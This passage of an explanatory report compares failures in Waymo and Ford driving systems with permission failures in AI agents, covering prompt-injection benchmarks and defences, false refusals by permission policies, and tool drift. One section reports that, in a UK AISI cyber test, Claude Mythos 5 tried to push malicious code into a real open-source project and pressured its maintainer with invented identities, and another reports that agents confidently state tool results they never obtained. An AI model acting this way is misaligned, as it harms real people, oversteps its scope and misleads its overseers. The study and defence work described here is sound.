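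A car can fail on such a road in several ways. The map may be wrong or incomplete. Perception may fail, meaning that the sensors or the software that interprets their data miss or misjudge what is on the road. Priority may also fail, meaning that the software recognises a hazard but gives it too little weight relative to something else.

### A utility pole in a Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Its software treated the space beside a wooden utility pole as usable, and the car hit the pole. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody.

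According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur only if four conditions held together:

1. The pole, or a similar permanent object, stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the object a low "damage score".
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over nearby.
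4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, which would let a car drive over a plastic bag but not into a bollard. If so, the sensors detected the pole, but the software misidentified it.

The map had no hard edge around the pole, so the planner could use the space there. An edge would have ruled out the path whatever the damage score. Even without one, a high damage score should have made the car avoid the pole, but the pole's score was low.

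Between 29 May and 3 June, Waymo gave all 672 affected vehicles new software that responds better to poles. It also added hard edges near poles to its map, and every car was using the new map by 6 June. The NHTSA filing lists the map and the driving software as separate recalled components. Under the filing, any map version from before the 4 June update is defective.

Since all four conditions had to hold, either change should prevent another collision with the same pole. But a new edge protects cars only at poles that Waymo has found and mapped, whereas better perception should also help at poles that the mapmakers missed or that a utility company puts up later. Waymo said the map work made sure that the map met its own specifications near poles, which implies that the old map fell short of them in places. Waymo didn't say how many edges it added, so it's unclear whether lapses like the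 one in the alley were rare or common.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving on a road with a 40 mph limit that its map and operating rules allowed it to use. Floodwater had made a section of the road impassable. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather.

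NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car identified the flood as "potentially untraversable" and then continued at reduced speed. According to Waymo, the defect is that its cars may slow down for such water on faster roads but not stop.

Perception therefore worked, at least well enough to detect the hazard. The map may also have been correct, since the lane was still there under the water. The error was in the choice of response. If the software estimates a 30 per cent chance that the water is too deep, slowing down suits the likelier case, a shallow puddle. But if the water is too deep, the car may still lose control, only at a lower speed. A good choice has to account for how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

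Waymo left the cause field blank in its filing. One possible reason for the weak response is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous, because traffic may be close behind. Ford had a similar worry about sudden braking in BlueCruise. This explanation is a guess about Waymo's software, and the filing neither supports it nor rules it out.

Waymo restricted its service the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The map was part of the remedy, although Waymo had not named it as part of the fault. These restrictions remove permission without improving how the car responds to a flood. They will keep cars off some roads that turn out to be dry, which is a false refusal, and they rely on someone predicting where water will collect. A car that met a flood outside the excluded places and times would still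 be running software that may slow the car but not stop it.

Waymo called this an interim remedy for the 3,791 recalled vehicles and wrote that it was developing a final one. NHTSA noted in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not supplied a remedy, and required an amended report. As of early December 2026, no final remedy appears to be public.

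### Closed ramps in Phoenix and coned-off lanes in the Bay Area

Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July, describes two groups of events.

In Phoenix, road crews had closed freeway ramps for planned construction and put up signs. Waymo's cars didn't recognise the signs and drove past them into the work zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven Waymo cars left open freeway lanes and drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way.

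Waymo says that in the Bay Area events its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It doesn't say how many of the seven cars each problem affected. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). This fits a car reacting to other traffic, but it is only one passenger's impression.

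The filing lists only the driving system as a recalled component, unlike the filing on the utility pole, and does not name the map as a cause. Missing map data may still have played a part in Phoenix. Those closures were planned, so an operator that knew of them could have closed the ramps in its lane graph, and the cars would not have needed to read the signs. Waymo's remedy also includes "operational changes" that better identify planned construction zones. Both facts suggest that the closures had not reached the cars' route planner in a usable form, though Waymo may instead have recorded the wrong ramp or the wrong hours.

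Waymo restricted freeway driving twice. The first restrictions followed the Phoenix events and lasted until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. It imposed new restrictions on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area events, while it looked for the causes. It decided on a recall on 8 June, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, all its vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software.

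The remedy addresses both stated causes. The new software is better at recognising freeway construction zones and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. The car also slows down when it detects that it may already be inside one. In that situation, it can now make more use of remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to the car's request for help with how to proceed. Waymo also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when it may be in a work zone. NHTSA's first version of the report, dated 17 June, described the planned remedy only in general terms and was to be updated once Waymo had deployed it.

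### More closed lanes after the remedy

Waymo's cars still entered closed freeway lanes after the June remedy, and in November 2026 the company issued another recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said that none involved a collision or an injury.

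On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, police on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

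The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department did so because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. As with the flood, the remedy so far is to withdraw the permission, and Waymo has not yet announced a final fix.

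A map that included every planned closure could have kept cars out of a construction zone like the one on Route 101, provided the data gave the right lanes and hours. It could have done little about the roadblock, which moved along the freeway with the police cars and lasted only a few minutes. The car had to infer from the police cars' behaviour that it no longer had permission to pass.

Waymo issued its other recall that day because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police officers directing traffic by hand. The company had fixed the software before it filed the notice. An officer's signal can override both a green light and a mapped lane, and no map made beforehand can include it.

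NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall of Waymo vehicles that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but moved again before the lights were off. A car that stops for a bus has detected it, so this looks more like a failure of priority than of the map. The fix for this recall is also in doubt. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online registry of incidents, the regulator began to examine on 6 November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it.

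### Hands-free through a work zone in Philadelphia

In the Philadelphia crash, unlike Waymo's cases, the car had a human driver who was responsible for watching the road. On 3 March 2024, at 3:16 a.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling north on Interstate 95 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. The map allowed that mode on this stretch, even in the work zone.

The limit in the work zone was 45 mph, down from the usual 55. Two cars, a Hyundai Elantra and a Toyota Prius, were stopped in the left lane. Moments earlier, another driver had swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers farther on. The Ford struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

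According to the car's records, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact. The system used a camera to monitor the driver's gaze, but it could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in line with it. The NTSB found that this would have let the driver use a phone without getting a warning.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicles. It attributed that failure to alcohol impairment, which cannabis use may have worsened, and to distraction, probably by a mobile phone. It found that the distraction stemmed from the driver overrelying on the hands-free system and misusing it. The driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, contributed to the crash. So did Ford's failure to adequately integrate its speed management with its partial automation, which permitted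 excessive speed, including in a work zone.

The extra speed more than doubled the distance the car needed to stop, from about 29 m at 45 mph to about 75 m at 72.4 mph, assuming hard braking at 7 m/s² and not counting reaction time. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to make the crash less severe. The Ford was also going too fast for its adaptive cruise control to slow it down for stationary vehicles.

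A map of the work zone would have helped only if BlueCruise had used it to limit the speed. Suppose Ford had required drivers to turn on Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, the optional feature that takes account of speed limits, and this driver had chosen the largest tolerance, 20 mph. If the system had detected the temporary limit, the highest cruising speed would have been 45 + 20 = 65 mph. If the camera had missed the sign and the map still held the usual limit, the highest cruising speed would have been 55 + 20 = 75 mph, and the driver could have gone as fast as before.

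A crash in San Antonio eight days earlier suggests that a lower speed limit might not have been enough. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode, travelling at 74.7 mph where the limit was 70, hit a stationary car and killed that car's driver. An accurate speed limit would have slowed the Mach-E by less than 5 mph. The NTSB listed the Mach-E driver's distraction first, then the Mach-E's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor.

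The NTSB recommended that Ford change BlueCruise in new vehicles to require that automatic emergency braking be on and that Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control use tolerances that limit excessive speeding. It also asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring so that the system can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone and can add up short glances away. Ford doesn't have to follow these recommendations, and they don't cover cars already on the road.

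### Map, perception or priority

The official findings on the map, perception and priority in each case are as follows, with inferences marked:

| Case | Map | Perception | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole, Phoenix | Lacked a hard road edge | Gave the pole a low damage score | No fault stated |
| Flood, San Antonio | No fault stated | Detected the water | Car slowed but did not stop |
| Closed ramps, Phoenix | Probably lacked the planned closures (inference) | Missed the closure signs | No fault stated |
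| Coned-off lanes, Bay Area | No fault stated | May have missed the work zone | May have put other hazards first |
| Crash, Philadelphia | No fault stated, but the rules let the driver speed hands-free in a work zone | Emergency braking did not respond to the stopped cars | Cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, by design |

In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB put the driver's own faults ahead of these. Ford's rule for using the map made the permission too broad, so the map itself may have been accurate in every detail.

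The manufacturer admits a map error only in the pole case. Yet in each of Waymo's cases, the car already had permission to be on the road or to use the space, and it kept that permission unless its own software recognised a reason to stop or turn away. So an error in perception or priority was enough to let it continue. Because of this, Waymo could respond to many different faults in the same way, by withdrawing permission in advance.

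### Why recall filings do not give a rate

The 13 events and 3,871 vehicles in the June recall are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the second figure is the number of cars that had the software, not the number of times they met a closed ramp or lane. Thirteen events would be a failure rate of 1 per cent if the fleet encountered 1,300 closures in that period, but 0.01 per cent if it encountered 130,000. Waymo's filing gives neither the number of closures nor the miles driven. Its "estimated percentage with defect" of 100 per cent means only that every recalled vehicle had the defective system.

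The 13 events are not a full count, because Waymo wrote that it restricted freeway driving in May after considering "these and other events". They fell on only three dates. If the seven Bay Area cars all met the same closure, their errors were closer to one repeated mistake than to seven independent ones, since every car ran the same kind of software.

The filings cannot show how much the June remedy helped. The spring events span 38 days, from 11 April to 18 May, and the 11 autumn incidents span 40 days, from 1 October to 9 November. The counts are similar but hard to compare, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the two recalls may not define an incident in the same way. The autumn incidents do show that entries continued after every driverless car had the new software.

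Crash statistics don't fill this gap. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, the figure excludes a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, although it may have endangered a road crew.

The count of crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as BlueCruise is incomplete. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how many incidents they report and in where they get their information. The data Ford's cars send to the company don't include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, so Ford may learn of a crash late or not at all.

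## What happened when software agents met systems their permissions did not fit?

Recall filings rarely show how often cars encountered roads that could have misled them, but researchers can test software agents on systems their permissions don't fit, repeat the test hundreds of times and count the failures.

Many tests of permission systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It gives an agent simulated tools, such as those for banking or office work, and 97 ordinary user tasks. In the attacked runs, some of the data contains a planted instruction, such as an order to send money to a stranger. Pairing user tasks with attackers' goals gives 949 cases.

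Researchers usually report three figures. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Clean completion is the share of user tasks the agent finishes without an attack, and completion under attack is the share it finishes during one. If an attack succeeds while a policy is in force, the policy contained a false permission. The drop in clean completion when researchers switch the policy on is a rough measure of false refusals. It misses any refusal the agent worked around, and scores can shift by a task or two because a language model doesn't act the same way every time.

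### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Progent, which sets conditions on the arguments of each tool call, blocked nearly all of the attacks and only slightly reduced task completion when there was no attack. Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. In their revised evaluation, as reported in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Task completion without an attack fell from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent, or from 77 to 74 of the 97 tasks. Completion under attack rose from 54.0 to 61.3 per cent, probably because an agent that cannot carry out the attacker's instruction is more likely to return to the user's task.

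In these runs Progent automatically approved every expansion of its policy, so the low attack rate must come from the policies the language model wrote. Shi and colleagues also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout, which probably kept false refusals down. *Bounded Agents* (2026) later ran Progent with hand-written policies and recorded no successful attacks.

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence, their own system, with several other defences. These are some of their results for the Chinese model Qwen3-max, in per cent:

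| Defence | Attack success | Clean completion | Completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 66.3 | 55.2 |
| ToolFilter | 1.5 | 48.3 | 46.2 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| ToolFence | 0.0 | 64.3 | 62.1 |

ToolFilter restricts the agent to a list of tools chosen for the task. CaMeL plans the task from the user's request alone and uses a separate, isolated model to process untrusted data. All three defences stopped almost every attack, but they reduced clean completion by amounts ranging from 2 points for ToolFence to 23 for CaMeL. In a subset of the runs, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 1.6 times for ToolFence.

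Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence one at a time, using a different benchmark and the model Llama 3.3. Without its checks on arguments, attack success rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. Without the reviewer that can add a missing permission during a task, attack success barely changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent, below the 40.1 per cent for an undefended agent. A permission list fixed at the start was therefore about as safe, but it refused steps that the task turned out to need.

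In a banking test, permissions that specified only the tool let through 89 per cent of the unauthorised calls. Adding rules about the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses cut this to 6 per cent, and no version refused a legitimate call. Li and colleagues had designed many of the unauthorised calls to break the rule on stages or the rule on uses, so the figures show that each rule works, but not how often it would block a real attacker.

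The calls that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. ToolFence requires the recipient to come from a trusted source, and the user's request counted as one.

Longer attacks were harder to stop. In the AgentLAB benchmark, the attacker spreads an instruction over several records that the agent reads during a task, so each step looks like part of the job. ToolFence cut the success rate of these attacks from 76.3 to 29.4 per cent on Qwen3-max. Its reviewer sometimes approved too broad a permission because the attacker had made the harmful action look necessary.

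### Where false refusals come from

How many tasks an agent completes under a policy depends heavily on the policy's rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies with the same enforcement program and the same GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 62.5 per cent of clean tasks under a policy that tracks where data came from, and 33.2 per cent under one that controls where information may flow. It completed 83.7 per cent with no policy, when the user's request was simply repeated after each batch of tool results.

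Crude rules can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks during an attack. In *CT0* (2026), a guard made of fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without the guard.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two recent models on 20 banking cases per condition, and both resisted every attack without any defence. Adding a strict allowlist cut clean completion from 100 to 80 per cent on both models, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. A list of known payees cannot distinguish a new landlord from a thief, since neither is on it. The sample is small and covers one kind of attack, but it suggests that as models get better at resisting planted instructions, a policy may prevent fewer attacks while still refusing as many legitimate actions.

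*Sapien* (2026) found that a detailed policy did not always block more tasks than a simple list of allowed tools, even though it had more conditions to fail. Across four models, agents completed 0 to 2 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with the list, and 1 to 5 fewer with the finer policy. But the finer policy did better than the list on two of the models, and also on another benchmark, Toolathlon. A language model wrote both kinds of permissions before the task began. It often left send_email off the list unless the request clearly called for it, because listing it would have let the agent send anything to anyone for the whole task. A finer rule could allow email to one person only, which made the permission easier to grant.

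Researchers can also count false refusals without running an agent. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) fed the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task to a permission gateway. The gateway allowed every call in 91 of the 97 tasks and wrongly blocked at least one call in each of the other six. It also blocked 523 of the 588 attackers' goals that the method could judge, and let 65 through. These results measure only the policy, since a live agent might have found another way to do the six tasks or ignored many of the 65 attacks.

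Refusals matter without an attacker as well. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, tested a simulated airline agent on 24 tasks that called for a refusal under the airline's policy and 26 that called for a permitted change, running each four times. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| System | Forbidden changes refused | Permitted changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.5 | 43.3 |
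| ToolGuard, fixed code | 96.9 | 21.2 |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9 | 58.7 |

ToolGuard checks a call when the agent proposes it. It prevented most of the remaining false permissions but halved the number of permitted changes the agent completed. PolicyGuide follows the whole conversation and tells the agent which step of the procedure comes next, such as confirming the customer's identity. It was about as strict as ToolGuard, yet the agent completed more changes with it than with no guard, so some of the drop in completed changes under ToolGuard was avoidable.

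### When the tools change

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the tools in *MCPEvol-Bench*, whereas the tools in the tests so far had worked as described. They took 123 MCP servers with 1,272 tools and had a language model edit the code in ways real developers do, such as adding a tool, changing its parameters or rewriting its description. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, and again after three and five rounds of edits. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10.

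After five rounds, GPT-5.4's task completion score had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, about 14 per cent each. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell only about 5 per cent. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions lowered scores the most, while removing tools made little difference.

In one task, a user wanted to know which morning trains ran from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted city names and returned all the trains between them. The new description included an accurate note that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between just two stations and missed the other trains between the cities.

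These agents read the new descriptions before they started, so their map was up to date. The test therefore shows that a changed set of tools can be harder to use, but not what happens when a description is out of date. Liu and colleagues had also kept only tasks that were solvable with the original tools, so some decline was likely after any change. As a check, they ran three models on 50 older versions of real servers, and scores were 4 to 12 per cent lower than on the current versions. This suggests that a task suited to one version may suit another less well, though it doesn't show that updates make agents worse.

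In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested each type of interface change separately, using a small open model and 300 dialogues. Renaming parameters lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, adding outdated examples to descriptions lowered it by 1.3, and adding one similar-looking tool lowered it by 4.7. Adding a tool to an agent's list can therefore cause mistakes even if the tool's description is accurate, because the agent has one more way to choose wrongly. When they combined the changes, 20 of the 22 calls that newly failed were malformed or incomplete, so a schema check would catch them. The other two were valid calls with the wrong content.

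In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice when a tool stops behaving as expected. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated systems, including a file store and a travel booking service. In each faulty run, one call went wrong in one of four ways: the call timed out, the tool had disappeared, the tool rejected an argument as if the argument had been renamed, or the tool returned a plausible but false result. The first three produced an error message.

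Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an error message, but in only 58.8 per cent of runs with a false result. They reported problems in 26.8 per cent of runs where the call had succeeded, so some detections of false results may have been due to chance. Models that reason at length before acting noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. Kraishan instructed one pair of models to check every result, which made no clear difference. None of the six models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, which may notice more problems.

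These results are relevant to Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that false refusals are easier to notice than false permissions. An agent usually gets an error message when a permission system refuses a call, but an ordinary result when the system wrongly allows one. The agents in Kraishan's test were good at noticing error messages and much worse at questioning ordinary results.

An agent that misses a fault may also hide it from the user. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6 to 26 per cent of runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The share reached 38 per cent when the tool returned only part of the data. When the tool flatly denied access, agents tended to admit they had failed. This is a reason for a permission system to refuse openly, because if it quietly removes forbidden files from search results, the agent may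 treat the shortened list as complete.

Software tests can miss a change that causes no error in the same way. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied code that had to be repaired after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite. After some of these updates, every call still succeeds but gives a different result. For example, a priority that the program used to print as a name now prints as the number 3. The test acts as the permission here, because a repair that passes may go into use.

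For each task, Chen and colleagues checked every repair that could be made from a fixed set of code fragments. Of the wrong repairs, 41 per cent passed tests on typical inputs. Adding one unusual input, based on the note that announced the change, cut this to 6.5 per cent. The extra input helped less in one case when models wrote whole programs themselves. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, made few mistakes, but of its wrong programs that ran without errors on the typical input, 48 per cent still passed with the extra test.

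### Internet access beyond the task

Those experiments used simulated systems or isolated computers, so a false permission harmed nobody. In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, acted against real people. Their task was to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents worked in virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems but had open access to the internet. AISI allowed this so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks.

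The agents were therefore meant to use only the simulated network and whatever sites they needed for downloads, but the permission covered the whole public internet. In the notation used earlier, P(M) included sending messages to strangers and submitting code to their projects, and much of that lay outside A(W).

AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

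The sandbox enforced the boundary AISI had set, and no agent broke out of its virtual machine, but the boundary was in the wrong place for this task. AISI had judged open network access an acceptable risk with earlier models. The same network settings became more dangerous as models became more capable, and AISI says it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough.

The permission made the actions possible but does not explain why the model took them. AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, but it also had not told them to stay off the open internet or leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within its scope. But agents also went beyond their scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

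In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model's choices in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This false belief does not fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour. A clearer description of the real world would therefore not reliably have stopped the attacks, whereas a narrower network permission could have. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

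Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The filters were off and the task was hard, so this figure is not an estimate for everyday use. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left.

Anthropic found related problems when it investigated other incidents involving its Claude models in cybersecurity work. It reports that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic was most concerned by a case in which Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. As in AISI's test, a working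 connection made the action possible, and the model used it. Anthropic considers these cases more serious than the examples of both behaviours it had described in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models.

Much like Waymo after its cars entered closed lanes, AISI responded by withdrawing permission in advance. It is giving its cyber tests the detailed network controls that all its other evaluations already had, and anyone who wants internet access for a test must now justify it. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. In July, its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after data began leaving through an anonymity network.

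### Mismatches that someone looks for

A Waymo car encounters a closed ramp by chance, so the risk depends mainly on how common such closures are and how much the car drives. But an attacker chooses where to act and, as with the web allowlists, needs only one unsafe entry, so a low share of wrong entries gives less protection than it seems to.

Low attack success rates need the same caution. Suppose an attack gets past a policy 1 per cent of the time, as in the Progent test, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. A policy that blocks an attack once may block it every time, but an attacker who finds a gap can reuse it against every agent with the same policy.

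The agent may also find the gap itself. A car does this to some extent, because its planner searches for any path its rules allow, which is how a Waymo car came to use the space beside the utility pole. But that car was searching a few metres of alley for somewhere to stop. The agents in AISI's test could try anything they could reach over an open internet connection, and a hard task gave them a reason to keep looking. Such an agent may do harm with a permission that no earlier task has used.

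## How can a machine detect that its map is wrong?

The Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs saying that the ramps were closed, so their cameras had the needed evidence in view. Software can use such evidence by predicting from the map what its sensors should observe and raising an alarm if the actual observations differ too much. For example, if the map shows a crosswalk at the next junction, the cameras should detect white stripes on the road there. Similarly, a call to a weather tool with a city's name should return a forecast if the tool's description is right. ModelPlex makes the same kind of comparison with a model of motion.

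The method works only where the map predicts something observable, so it cannot catch a street closure that has no barrier or sign. The prediction also has to allow for obstructions. When a bus hides a crosswalk, the missing stripes are not evidence of a change, so Lambert and Hays use laser distance measurements to exclude mapped features that are hidden from view. *OASIS-Map* (2026), a study of robots that map the same rooms on repeated visits, shows the risk of mistaking an object the detector missed for one that was removed. One method it tested did this and correctly recognised only 15 per cent of the objects that had stayed in place.

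### How large a difference is too large?

Suppose the map places a kerb 2.0 m to the right of the car's estimated position, and the car's laser scanner measures 2.6 m. Engineers call the difference of 0.6 m the innovation. Whether it is suspicious depends on how large the ordinary errors are. If the scanner's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the position estimate's error has one of 0.2 m, and the two errors are independent, the variance of the innovation is

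S = 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 m².

The test divides the square of the innovation by this variance:

0.6² / 0.05 = 7.2.

A detector can test the map by taking the innovation, which is the difference between a measurement and the value predicted from the map, squaring it and dividing by its variance. If the map is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, the result exceeds 6.63 in only 1 per cent of measurements, so the detector can raise an alarm above that threshold. For several measurements at once, the innovation becomes a vector ν with covariance matrix S, and the test compares νᵀS⁻¹ν with a threshold from the chi-squared distribution.

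The same kerb may go unnoticed between tall buildings, where satellite positioning is poor. If the standard deviation of the position error grows to 0.5 m, the result falls to 0.36/0.26, or about 1.4, which is too low to raise an alarm. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a test that runs continuously, because ten independent tests a second would produce an alarm every ten seconds, on average, on a perfect map.

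An alarm doesn't show whether the map, the scanner or the position estimate is at fault. In 2019, Pannen and others proposed a method that helps to tell these faults apart by estimating the car's position twice. Lambert and Hays describe it as running two particle filters, programs that track many possible positions for the car and give more weight to those that fit the latest measurements. Both filters use odometry, the car's record of its own movement. One also uses satellite positioning, and the other also uses the lane markings and road edges that the camera detects.

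If a road crew has moved the lanes 1 m to the left and the map still has the old ones, matching the camera's detections to the map places the car about 1 m too far to the right, while the satellite estimate doesn't shift. Simple classifiers use the two estimates and the innovations (the differences between predicted and actual measurements) to decide whether the map is out of date. A satellite error of 1 m would produce the same disagreement, so the method needs satellite errors to be smaller than the changes it looks for. It would also struggle with a change that doesn't affect either estimate, such as a new crosswalk.

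### Detectors trained on artificial changes

Lambert and Hays instead trained neural networks to detect whether a picture of the map matched a camera image of the same place. Real changes are too rare to supply enough training examples, so they made artificial ones by altering correct maps in six ways, such as deleting a crosswalk, adding a bike lane or changing the type of a lane marking. They kept 200 recordings of drives with real changes for the final test.

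Their main networks scored about 84 to 91 per cent on artificial changes absent from their training data, but only about 67 to 73 per cent on real ones. Each score is the average of the accuracy on changed and unchanged places, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. The best network detected 72 per cent of the real changes and correctly identified 74 per cent of the unchanged places.

A control experiment helps explain the drop. A network given only the map, with no view of the road, still scored 84 per cent on the artificial changes. It must have learned to recognise edited maps, for example by an odd arrangement of crosswalks. On real changes it scored about 54 per cent, little better than guessing. A high score on artificial changes is therefore weak evidence that a detector is comparing the map with the road.

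The test on real changes also assumed that the car's exact position was known, which made it easier than everyday driving in that respect. Lambert and Hays concluded that their detectors were still far from accurate enough to use in a vehicle.

### Results since 2021

Later work has not clearly done better on real changes. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) present *RTMap*, a network that locates the car, detects changes and redraws the map at the same time. They trained it on artificially altered maps and tested it on added and removed crosswalks, using the part of Lambert and Hays's dataset that they say contains real changes. RTMap detected 48.9 per cent of the changes and correctly identified 66.0 per cent of the unchanged places, an average of 57.4 per cent. Lambert and Hays's method averaged 54.1 per cent in the same test. Both results are lower than the 2021 scores, but the two sets of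 figures are not comparable because this test covered only crosswalks.

Better training data can narrow the gap between artificial and real changes. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*, edited maps by hand to imitate plausible changes, such as a wider road or a new merge, instead of altering them with a script. A detector trained on scripted changes lost 36 percentage points of accuracy when tested on real changes instead of artificial ones, while one trained on the handmade changes lost only 3.5. The second detector's score on artificial changes is therefore a much better guide to its performance on real roads, but that score was modest, at about 65 per cent averaged over four kinds of change.

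Bateman, Xu and colleagues at the self-driving company Nuro had found the same gap in their own data. *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models* (2024) tested whether models could produce a correct current map from the company's 2020 maps and 2023 sensor data. Training on artificial errors did not prepare the models well for three years of real changes.

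Many newer datasets still contain no real changes. *SceneEdited* (Lin, Chin and colleagues, 2025) has more than 23,000 changed objects in city scenes, all of them artificial. *FOCUS* (2026) tests a detector for warehouse robots in two simulated warehouses. *Online Geometric Change Detection via Scene Decomposition* (2026) reports that its method fully detected 89.4 per cent of hand-labelled changed objects, compared with 10.6 per cent for a simpler method that compares each laser scan with the whole map. But it looks for solid objects that have appeared or disappeared, which have a shape that a laser can measure directly, unlike a dashed line that has become continuous.

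### Why most alarms are false

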